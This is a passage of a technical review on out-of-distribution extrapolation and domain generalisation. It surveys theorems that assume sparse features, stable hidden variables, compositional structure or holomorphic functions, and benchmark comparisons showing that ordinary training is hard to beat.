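In the other three tasks, the transformed inputs still lie outside the training range, so the model must also extrapolate correctly. For the planets, the features were the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. Kepler's third law is linear in these features, and linear regression recovered its exponents almost exactly. The network had the same features and a similar training error, but its predictions did not follow this linear relationship outside the training range.

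Aguilar and colleagues also bound how well any method can choose between two candidate functions from noisy data. If the candidates differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) over the training range, and n measurements have noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing correctly is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

in the worse of the two cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, this is 52% for 100 measurements and 69% for 10,000. More data inside the range do help eventually, unless the candidates agree there exactly. The bound says nothing useful about the sine experiment, which had no noise, so the network's failure there reflects its default preferences more than a lack of data.

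A model that fits its training data better can extrapolate worse. In a test with periodic functions of several variables, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than the correct features within the training range (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about thirty times as large outside it.

Networks in these experiments often extrapolate poorly, but not always. In Nzoyem's tests, a standard network's squared error on a wavy synthetic function rose from 0.0002 inside the training range to 2.37 outside it. On the air-quality sensor data, the error was lower outside the range (0.23) than inside (0.32).

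Developers can choose between candidate models by testing them on a strip of data just beyond the region used for fitting. Aguilar and colleagues compared this method with cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the same region, on 300 samples from sin x. Testing on the strip selected the periodic model every time, while cross-validation selected it 81.3% of the time and otherwise chose a polynomial. The method works only if the candidates' predictions already differ within the strip. For example, holding out the most recent emeralds can't distinguish the green hypothesis from the grue one before 2030, because both predict green emeralds until then.

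## Which assumptions make extrapolation provable?

Different functions can fit the training data equally well and still disagree outside the source's support, so a guarantee there needs an assumption that rules out the wrong ones. Researchers have proved guarantees under several such assumptions. One is that the correct rule uses few features, and another is that it depends on a hidden part of the input that has not changed. Others are that new inputs combine familiar parts, or that they differ from familiar inputs by a familiar change. A further assumption is that the function is so smooth that its values in one region determine its values in another.

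### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct rule f depends on at most k of the n input features. The learner considers only rules that obey the same limit, and returns any rule h that labels every training example correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of h is then at most ε on every target where the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features may change in any way. The number of training examples must be at least

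C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features are fixed.

Whether f and h disagree about an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same joint distribution in both domains, f and h disagree equally often in both, so the standard learning-theory bound on their disagreement in the source also holds in the target.

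The term k log n comes from not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly with the number of features, n. For k = 5, it is about 35 with 1,000 features and 69 with a million.

The match has to include the features of h as well as those of f. In the cats and dogs example, suppose one feature records the animal and another the colour of the top-left pixel. The rule that swaps its answers when the pixel turns yellow uses both features, so the learner cannot choose it if k is 1. If k is 2, the learner might choose it, and the theorem would then cover only targets where that pixel stays red. Limiting k to 1 also excludes "grue", which depends on the date as well as the stone.

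Assuming sparsity does not help a learner choose between two rules that use equally few features. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, "has the shape of a cow" and "has a green background" each use one feature and fit the data perfectly. A learner that picks the background rule is guaranteed to work only on targets where shape and background still go together.

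The joint distributions can differ as long as every event that is defined by the relevant features and has a target probability of at least ε has a source probability at least r times as large. This is the overlap condition behind importance weights, applied only to the features that f and h use. The required sample size then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If no available rule is perfect, the target error is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any available rule. This bound again includes the joint error λ, which developers cannot estimate without target labels.

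The number of features a rule uses also depends on how the data are represented. No single pixel shows whether an animal is a cat, and rotating a dataset's coordinates can make a rule that used one feature use all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on k weighted sums of the features, like those a neural network's first layer computes. Source and target must then match on the sums that f and h use.

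However, learning can be impossible if the weights can take any value. Suppose a single rule rounds a weighted sum down and outputs 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. For points at 2, 4 and 8 along one axis, a weight of 0.625 gives 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5, so the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Choosing the right weight can give any labelling of any number of points spaced this way, so the VC dimension is infinite and no sample is large enough. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree describe the boundary between the labels, a condition that ReLU networks meet. The number of examples needed to find the right sums then grows with k × n instead of k log n. With k = 5 and 1,000 features, that is 5,000 instead of 35.

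They also used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained logistic regression on people in California, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and tested it on people in Texas. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

| Columns the model uses (of 711) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
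| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points while accuracy in California hardly changed, so testing on more Californians would not have revealed the problem. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association, not a check of the theorem, because the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features and nobody knows which features the correct rule uses.

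### A hidden part that stays the same

Kong and colleagues assume that each input comes from two hidden variables, a stable part c that determines the label and a changing part s, such as the camera angle or the background. They don't require the labelling rule to use few pixels.

x = g(c, s), y = g_y(c)

The function g is invertible, so the input contains all the information about c and s. The target's value of c occurs in the source, but its value of s does not. If a model can recover c, a classifier trained on source values of c will label the target correctly. Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about when the data determine c, both for one source distribution and a single unlabelled target input.

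The dense-shift theorem lets s affect every pixel, as camera angle and lighting do. It requires g and its inverse to be smooth, c to have finitely many possible values, and s to stay close to the source:

distance from the target's s to the source's range ≤ D/(2J)

D is the smallest distance between images with the target's c and images with any other c, measured at the edge of the source's range of s. J limits how fast an image can change as the hidden variables change. If D is 12 and J is 2, s may move 3 units beyond the source, which changes the image by at most 6. The method picks the value of c that explains the target image with the smallest move in s. This value is correct because an image cannot be less than 6 away from each of two classes that are 12 apart. The argument fails when the camera has moved so far that only the cat's back is visible, since the back could belong to several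 animals. Kong and colleagues add that the limit may be too strict, since J is a worst case over all images.

The sparse-shift theorem doesn't limit how far the target domain can be from the source. It requires that s affect only a small part of the image, which means either no more pixels than s has dimensions, or only pixels that c doesn't affect. The pixels that s doesn't affect must be enough to determine c, and they must depend on each other, so that a model cannot generate them as independent pieces. This dependence allows the model to find the unaffected region and match it to source images, so it can still recognise a cow on the moon. The theorem doesn't apply if s changes the pixels needed to determine c, as when a small blot hides the top stroke of a 7 and makes it look like a 1.

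Fog changes nearly every pixel, so only the dense-shift theorem could apply to the pedestrian detector (target B). It would cover thin fog at most, and the company could not calculate how thin the fog must be without knowing g.

Kong and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data with two classes and one target input per run. Their method was right in 69% to 78% of runs under dense shifts and 70% to 76% under sparse ones, while a model trained only on the source was right in 45% to 59%. With 50 runs per setting, each figure has a standard error of about six points. Accuracy under dense shifts did not fall steadily as the target moved away, so these results cannot show where the theoretical limit lies. The method also fell well short of the exact recovery of c that the theorems describe for an ideal estimator.

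One experiment tested photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The starting point was a method that adapts a network to each test image by having it reconstruct hidden patches. An added step made the predicted label less uncertain, as a substitute for matching c to a value common in the source. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 15 kinds, including simulated fog (from 44.7% to 47.8%), but fell by up to ten points for three kinds of blur.

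The most direct test of the contrast between the theorems added noise of varying strength to a patch of varying size in each small photograph. As the noise grew stronger, the error of an existing test-time method stayed almost constant for small patches but rose sharply for large ones. This fits the theorems, although one would also expect it without them, because a small patch hides little of the image however strong the noise is.

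### Familiar parts in new combinations

Suppose a laboratory has tested drugs A and B separately at several doses, but never together. Every dose of each drug occurs in the source, but any combination has zero probability there. If the effects add up, and A reduces the share of surviving cancer cells by 20 percentage points and B by 30, then both together reduce it by 50. Additivity assumes that the drugs don't interact, which is often false.

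*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists other assumptions that earlier work has used for such problems, including that the outcomes of combined treatments follow a small number of underlying patterns and that hidden variables respond linearly to an intervention. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) assumes that a hierarchy of hidden concepts, each linked to only a few others, generates the data. New combinations of concepts are then predictable, but only if the data determine what the concepts are, which requires further conditions.

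Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that even data that vary one factor at a time can reveal interactions, if random variation enters in the right place. Their model is

Y = Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · X + h_k(noise))

The functions f_j give the separate effect of each factor. Each g_k is a curve applied to a weighted sum of factors, which produces the interactions. The noise is inside the curve, and the interaction part must always increase with the noise.

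To see why this helps, suppose that Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + noise), where the noise is normal with variance 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the median of Y is e, about 2.7. In about one experiment in six, the noise exceeds 1 and Y exceeds e², about 7.4, which is the median of Y when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Single-factor experiments therefore show the curve at values that would require both factors if there were no noise. If the noise were instead added after taking the exponential, its spread would give no information about the curve.

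The assumption about the noise carries the whole argument. The formula

Y = exp(noise) · (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1)

gives exactly the same distribution of results in every single-factor experiment. With both factors at 1, however, its median is 2e − 1, about 4.4, instead of 7.4. Šola and colleagues exclude this formula by requiring every curve with noise inside it to involve at least two factors. No single-factor experiment could show whether they were right to.

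If all the assumptions hold, the single-factor data determine the distribution of Y for every combination of values within the tested ranges. Among other things, no two curves may involve exactly the same factors, no curve may be a polynomial, and the noise must enter different curves at different rates of growth. If it enters them in proportion, two models with different interactions can agree on all the training data. The neural networks that Šola and colleagues train do not enforce all these conditions and usually include only one interaction curve.

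The method was trained on single drugs and tested on drug pairs in two collections of cancer drug experiments. The errors are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the training responses.

| Collection | Method of Šola and colleagues | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The method clearly performed best on the first collection, but the additive network, which allows no interactions, performed best on the second. An error near 1 is also large, because predictions then typically miss by about one standard deviation of the single-drug responses. In another test, the method used 39 experiments that varied one training setting at a time to predict how well a small neural network would perform with new combinations of five settings. It had the lowest average error on seven of eight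 tasks, though its lead on one of the seven was negligible.

### Familiar changes from a familiar starting point

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, represent inputs outside the training support as new combinations of familiar parts. Their model predicts the label of x from a training input x′, called the anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′.

The method learns from all pairs of training inputs, predicting the label of one from the other, called the anchor, and the difference between them. The model that predicts an electric car's range was trained on temperatures from 0 to 20 degrees. To predict at 30 degrees, it can use the anchor 15 and the difference 15. The training data include a temperature of 15 and pairs that are 15 degrees apart, such as 2 and 17, but they don't include an anchor of 15 with a difference of 15, because 30 degrees is above the highest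 training temperature.

Extrapolating to the new combination requires a link between the parts. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the correct function is a sum of p products, each multiplying a number that depends only on the difference by a number that depends only on the anchor:

h(x) = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′)

With p = 1, we can fill in a missing entry of a two-by-two table from the other three. If the first row is 2 and 6, and the second row starts with 4, the second row is twice the first, so the missing entry is 12. The function 2^x has this form, because 2^(x′+Δ) = 2^Δ · 2^x′.

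Two other assumptions make the theorem work. The source must cover three of the four blocks of the table, each by a margin that a factor κ describes, so that only the fourth block is new. The factors f and g must also vary enough, by at least σ² in every direction, within the block that combines the familiar differences with the familiar anchors. If the outputs are at most M and the source error is small enough, then for squared loss

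target error ≤ source error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

If κ, M and σ are all 1, the target error is at most 65 times the source error. Halving σ raises the factor to 1,025.

The method can extrapolate at most one width of the training range beyond its edge. Training temperatures differ by at most 20 degrees, so no anchor can be used to predict above 40 degrees. The guarantee weakens before that point. Predicting at 39 degrees requires an anchor near 20 and a difference near 20, but the source pairs anchors near 20 only with small or negative differences, and differences near 20 only with anchors near 0. The guarantee therefore requires the factors to vary enough within a narrow block of small differences and cold anchors. Smooth functions hardly change there, so σ is tiny.

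In tests on one-dimensional functions, the method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the repeated structure of periodic functions, which keeps p small. That may not fully explain it, since x² needs only three products: (x′ + Δ)² = Δ² + 2Δx′ + x′². Low-degree polynomials also change little over a narrow block, which makes σ small.

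The table gives average errors on new goals and objects. The first three tasks use simulated robots, and the error is the distance from the goal.

| Task | Expert that gave the demonstrations | Ordinary network | Anchors and differences in an ordinary network | Anchors and differences with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a new position | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object to a new position | 0.012 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
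| Move a ball with a robotic hand | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |
| Predict where to grasp an object | – | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |

Comparing the last two columns shows that most of the improvement comes from the products, since giving an ordinary network anchors and differences usually helped little. Reaching was easy enough that a linear model also had an error of 0.007.

The method also needs inputs whose differences are meaningful, such as temperatures. Subtracting the pixels of a clear street from those of a foggy one yields "fog" only if the two photos show the same scene. For the grasping task, Netanyahu and colleagues first compressed the objects' shapes into a few numbers. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) interprets the method as a special case of composition, in which the two sets of factors are the parts and the sum of products combines them.

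*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. In its main example, a model has learned the paths of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60 and must predict the path at 65. It takes the path at 60 as its anchor and applies the transformation that an extra 5 units of speed produced in training. The transformation can also add a step, as when a polynomial of degree 9 extends one of degree 8, or apply a second function to the output of the first.

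Some extrapolation guarantees assume that a single familiar transformation connects the new task to a familiar one, called the anchor. They also assume that developers know how the training tasks are related, for instance that one task is another followed by sorting. At test time, the model receives a few labelled examples from the new task and uses them to search for the right anchor and transformation. These examples make the problem closer to supervised adaptation than to domain generalisation.

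Finding the right decomposition was the hardest part. In one test, a language model had to determine whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden set of positions were 1. It was trained on sets of two to five positions and tested on sets of six, each made by adding one position to a set of five. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 52.9% accuracy, barely above chance, and the relational method reached 66.1%. When the model was given the correct five-position task, it reached 100%. On new combinations of text operations, such as removing vowels from an interleaved word, ordinary fine-tuning scored 19.8%, step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote 30.2%, and the relational method 45.3%. Supplying the correct operations raised the score to 76%. The method still cannot solve tasks that require a transformation unlike any in training, and Ousherovitch and Wang warn that errors may accumulate when a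 task needs several transformations in a row.

### Functions that one region determines

For some functions, extrapolation requires no overlap between training and test inputs. A holomorphic function has a derivative even when its inputs are complex numbers (a + bi). Polynomials, exponentials and sines are holomorphic everywhere. If two holomorphic functions agree on any interval, they agree throughout the connected region where both are holomorphic, so in principle exact data from the interval determine the function everywhere in that region. Real data, however, are finite and noisy.

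Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, work out how far one can go. Suppose that a function of one variable is known on the interval from −1 to 1, and that we fit a polynomial of degree n. How far the function stays holomorphic around the interval is measured by a number ρ, and we can extrapolate to the interval from −ω to ω if

ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ

The extrapolation error then shrinks roughly as n · (ζ/ρ)ⁿ, where ζ is the left-hand side, but noise in the data can grow by a factor of up to n · ζⁿ. For ω = 1.25, ζ is 2. If ρ is 4, raising n from 10 to 20 reduces the error term from about 0.01 to 0.00002 but raises the bound on noise growth from about 10,000 to 20 million.

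Smoothness along the real line is not enough to extrapolate far. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but it is infinite at the imaginary number i. This singularity limits the Bernstein ellipse parameter ρ to about 2.41, so polynomials fitted between −1 and 1 can extrapolate only to about ±1.41.

The main theorem concerns functions of many variables, where most variables matter less and less. With m training inputs drawn evenly from −1 to 1 in every variable, the largest error anywhere in a box that extends to ω_i in variable i is at most about

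C · (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

plus a term for noise. Here p lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the influence of later variables falls off faster. With p = 1/2, the error is proportional to log⁴ m / m. The logarithm matters in practice: if it is the natural one, a million examples count as only about 27.

How large the box can be depends on the smoothness of the function. If it extends equally far in every variable, the condition is

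ω + √(ω² − 1) < (1 + ε/B)^(p/(2−p))

where B is the total roughness of the function over all variables and ε measures how far into the complex numbers it remains holomorphic. If ε/B is 7 and p is 1/2, the right-hand side is 2, so the box can extend to just below 1.25. Inside it, the error shrinks at the same rate as within the training range. Variables that matter very little may extend much further, and without any limit as one goes down the list.

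Unlike bounds based on the distance between source and target, this one goes to zero as noise-free data accumulate, even if the whole target lies outside the source's support. It needs no importance weights and no target inputs. But the set of polynomials the learner chooses from depends on the box, so developers must know roughly where the target's inputs can fall. That is much less information about the target than adaptation uses. For example, a company that sells its car in a hotter country could specify, without collecting any data, that temperatures there stay below 35 degrees.

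The estimator is impractical because it would have to fit a separate polynomial for each of a very large number of sets of terms and keep the best. Adcock and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks, but only for networks specially constructed to imitate the polynomials. In their experiments, more conventional networks extrapolated better with more training data, on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on a simulation of fluid flow.

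The theorem fails for functions that are not holomorphic. If the car's software starts limiting the battery at 30 degrees, the range has a kink there that measurements below 20 degrees can't detect. Yes/no labels jump from 0 to 1, so this kind of guarantee applies to numerical predictions but not directly to classifiers.

### Covered parts and assumed forms

The assumptions divide the work between the source data and the form of the function in different ways.

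| Assumption | What the source must cover | What the assumption supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Few features | The features that the correct and the learned rule use, jointly | Nothing else affects either rule |
| Stable hidden part | The target's value of the stable part | The rest of the input does not affect the label and leaves the stable part recognisable |
| Interactions from single factors | The range of each factor separately | The form of the interactions and the place where noise enters |
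| Familiar changes | The anchors, the differences and most of their combinations | A sum of products that fills in the rest |
| Holomorphic function | A region around which the function is smooth enough | The function's values there determine its values in a larger box |

In the first two rows, the target overlaps with the source once we ignore anything irrelevant to the label. The last row requires no overlap, so the guarantee depends entirely on the assumed form of the function. Composition and familiar changes need both overlap and an assumed form, because the source covers the parts and the assumed form specifies how they combine.

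For the pedestrian detector, this suggests recording pedestrians in light haze. The model could then extend the change from clear weather to haze by up to about one further step of the same size. The company could instead record fog on empty streets, which is safer than recording it among pedestrians, and combine it with clear-weather footage of pedestrians. But fog hides pedestrians, so an additive model would be wrong where errors are most dangerous.

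## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

These methods usually don't beat ordinary training by much. When researchers tune every method with equal care, ordinary training on the pooled source data comes close to the specialised methods for domain generalisation. Unlabelled target data have brought clear gains on only a few realistic datasets. The results also depend on how developers choose a method's settings and whether the benchmark penalises models that rely on unstable features.

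### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets for testing domain generalisation, each with several domains, such as the four picture styles of PACS. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the one left out. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

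The study used three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations of settings. The first picks the model most accurate on held-out data from the source domains. The second leaves out one source domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third, the oracle, uses labelled target data, which real developers would not have.

| Method (average accuracy over seven datasets) | Chosen on held-out source data | Chosen on left-out source domains | Chosen on target labels |
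|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Robust optimisation | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. CORAL and the adversarial method had no target data in these tests, so they could only align the sources with each other.

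Their version of ordinary training also beat the best results they had found in earlier papers, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspected this was because they used a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images), and said rival methods might also gain from these techniques.

Averages across datasets hide a large difference on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the target. When target labels guided the choice of settings, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy there and ordinary training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ordinary training. When held-out source data guided the choice, every method scored about 52% on Colored MNIST, because a model that relies on colour scores best on the source data.

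Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether anyone should expect a network trained on photos to recognise cartoons. In practice, the easiest solution would be to label a small set of cartoons.

### Newer comparisons of domain generalisation methods

Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed because of additional tuning.

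Small differences in these tables may not reappear when the experiments are repeated. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran the comparison of ordinary training and CORAL on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras at four locations. In the earlier benchmark results, CORAL scored 47.6% and ordinary training 46.1%. In the rerun, ordinary training scored 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%.

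Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and chose all settings using held-out source data. The table shows tests with several source domains, and its last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on labelled target data.

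| Task | Ordinary training | Average of eight specialised methods | Best of the eight | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 63.0% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (same inputs) | 67.9% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
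| Positive or negative sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That fits the last row, but eight points on motor faults is a real improvement. However, the best-method column lists whichever method scored highest on the target data, which developers can't know beforehand. For example, one method had the highest accuracy on kitchen actions with video and sound, but was worse than ordinary training on motor faults. A developer choosing a method in advance should expect a result closer to the average.

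New methods generally do better in the papers that introduce them. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that its own method clearly beat a simple baseline on every network tested, while other recent methods often lost their lead or fell behind the baseline when the pretrained network was already good.

These results may be weak partly because stability across the training domains does not carry over to unseen ones. Galstyan and colleagues identified two common patterns of failure. In one, a method makes the representations of the training domains match, but those of unseen domains still differ. In the other, the representations match across all domains, but those of the unseen domains lose information that the classifier needs. One would expect the first pattern when there are fewer training domains than unstable features.

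### The same shifts with and without unlabelled data

DomainBed gives no method any target data, so it cannot show how much such data would help. WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a change of hospital or country, comes closest to a direct comparison. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and left the labelled training and test data unchanged, so scores with and without the extra data are comparable.

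Most of these datasets test domain generalisation when a model trains only on the labelled data. CivilComments instead tests accuracy on demographic groups that the training data already include. Adding unlabelled target data turns the test into one of domain adaptation. For two datasets, though, the unlabelled data come from other domains, so the model still trains on no target data.

Each dataset has its own measure, such as accuracy in the worst region, but a higher score is always better.

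| Dataset | Source of the unlabelled data | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training | Best method with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue from a new hospital | Target hospital | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| FMoW: land use in later satellite images | Target years and regions | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| PovertyMap: wealth in new countries | Target countries | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
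| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in new fields | Target fields | 50.5 | – | 49.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: activity of new kinds of molecule | Target molecules | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| Amazon: star ratings by new reviewers | Target reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| iWildCam: animals at new camera locations | Other locations | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Other comments | 66.6 | – | 66.9 |

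The extra data clearly helped on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On the other six datasets, the best method was either slightly worse than ordinary training or differed from it by no more than the noise. Domain-adversarial training was worse than ordinary training on all six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tried it, though the difference was negligible on FMoW and iWildCam.

A contrastive pretraining method did best on Camelyon17, and Noisy Student did best on FMoW. Neither tries to match the source and target distributions. Noisy Student labels the target images with a fully trained model, then trains a new model on those labels. FixMatch is similar but uses its own labels from the start of training, and it did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the constant changes in FixMatch's labels may do harm.

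Data augmentation without any target data raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than the 9.4 points from unlabelled data. The augmentation changes colours at random, which imitates differences in how hospitals stain tissue, so it relies on people knowing in advance roughly how the target data would differ.

Labels for the extra images helped far more than the unsupervised methods did. For FMoW, Sagawa and colleagues also had the correct labels for the images that those methods used without labels. Training on the labels raised the score from 34.8 to 58.7, and the best unsupervised method achieved about an eighth of that gain. On iWildCam, the labels raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0, while the same images without labels did not help.

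Adaptation methods can beat ordinary training on some shifts. When Sagawa and colleagues checked their code on a standard test with photos as the source and sketches as the target, every method except CORAL did so. But success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on others, and the older image benchmarks for adaptation consist mainly of changes of style.

The methods that worked on images also depend on augmentation, and there are no equally good augmentations for molecules or text. Cropping a photo of an animal doesn't change the animal's species, but removing an atom may change what a molecule does.

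### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues also tested which methods help with diversity shift (features that appear on one side only) and which with correlation shift (features on both sides that go with the labels differently). The formula for correlation shift is

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Here p and q are the training and test densities, and T is the set of feature values that occur in both the training and test data. Suppose half of the digits are red and half are green in both. If 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones have the label 1 in training, and these percentages swap in the test data, the sum over the two labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for each colour. The correlation shift is then ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, and the diversity shift is 0.

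Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if it did better than ordinary training, −1 if it did worse and 0 if the results were too close to tell apart.

| Method | Total on four diversity-shift datasets | Total on three correlation-shift datasets |
|---|---|---|
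| RSC, which mutes the features a network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD, which matches feature distributions | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet, which reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| Risk extrapolation | −1 | +1 |
| Robust optimisation | −1 | +1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | −2 | −3 |

No method had a positive total in both groups. This roughly fits the theory that matching distributions can help when image style changes, and that penalising differences between the sources' errors can help when an unstable correlation is the problem.

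But the evidence that these methods beat ordinary training is thin. The gains on diversity shift were often tiny. On PACS, for example, MMD scored 81.7% and ordinary training scored 81.5%. The positive totals for risk extrapolation and robust optimisation came entirely from Colored MNIST. Neither method clearly beat ordinary training on CelebA (faces) and NICO (animals and vehicles), the correlation-shift datasets made of real photos.

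The results on Colored MNIST and CelebA also relied on labelled target data to choose the settings. Ye and colleagues explain that held-out source data can be misleading under correlation shift, because very high source accuracy often means the model uses the unstable feature. With settings chosen using target data, IRM scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, against 29.9% for ordinary training, but DomainBed suggests that most of this advantage disappears when the settings are chosen using only source data.

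### Tuning without target labels

Adaptation methods have more settings than ordinary training, such as how strongly to align the domains, and the best values differ between datasets. Many papers choose them using target labels. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that, on one benchmark, all the methods it was compared with had reported results from models chosen by target accuracy. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) calls this a long-standing practice and mentions a milder version, in which researchers choose the settings using 300 labelled target images.

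*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues against using target labels only for tuning, since training on them often works better. It also warns against choosing settings by source error, which can be a very biased estimate of target error when the domains are far apart.

Several scores are meant to predict target accuracy without target labels. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested them with 20 adaptation methods that do not train a neural network and three that do. It used four simulated datasets and eight real ones, which include images, text, tabular data and brain signals, with 51 shifts between real domains. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with actual target accuracy.

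| Score | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels (for comparison) | Accuracy on other target data | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | Adapts from source to target, then back again using the predicted target labels, and checks how many source labels it recovers | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Source accuracy, reweighted to represent the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Consistency of predictions on mixtures of target inputs | 0.34 |
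| Three others, including prediction entropy | How certain the predictions are, for example | 0.06 or less |

Even the two best scores were unreliable for individual models. When either was close to 1, the actual accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Circular validation can also give a perfect score to a model that gets every target label wrong. This would happen in the earlier example where alignment reversed every label, because adapting back along the same alignment would reverse the labels again and recover every source label.

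Some methods lost up to 10% in accuracy when their settings were chosen by the best label-free score instead of with target labels. Simple methods did best on average. One of them, linear optimal transport, shifts and stretches the source data linearly so that their mean and covariance match the target's. It raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on newsgroup posts and from 54% to 64% on handwritten digits, but only from 56% to 57% on Office-Home, a set of photos and drawings of household objects. Reweighting was usually about as accurate as no adaptation. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the source probably did not cover the target in the image datasets.

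In simulations where the type of shift was known, one method that maps source points onto target points raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the inputs within each class had moved. This equalled the accuracy from training on target labels. Under label shift, where the class proportions change, the same method reduced accuracy from 85% to 60%. Developers who don't know which shift they face therefore risk a large drop in accuracy.

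Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues used target accuracy to decide which score each method should use.

Choosing between methods is also difficult. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained nine adaptation methods for each of seven shifts between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays. For each shift, they saved 150 versions of each method and then had to pick one of the 1,350 for use.

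| Way of choosing | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 90.8% |
| Their new method | 84.5% |
| Best existing label-free score | 81.5% |
| Source error | 80.7% |

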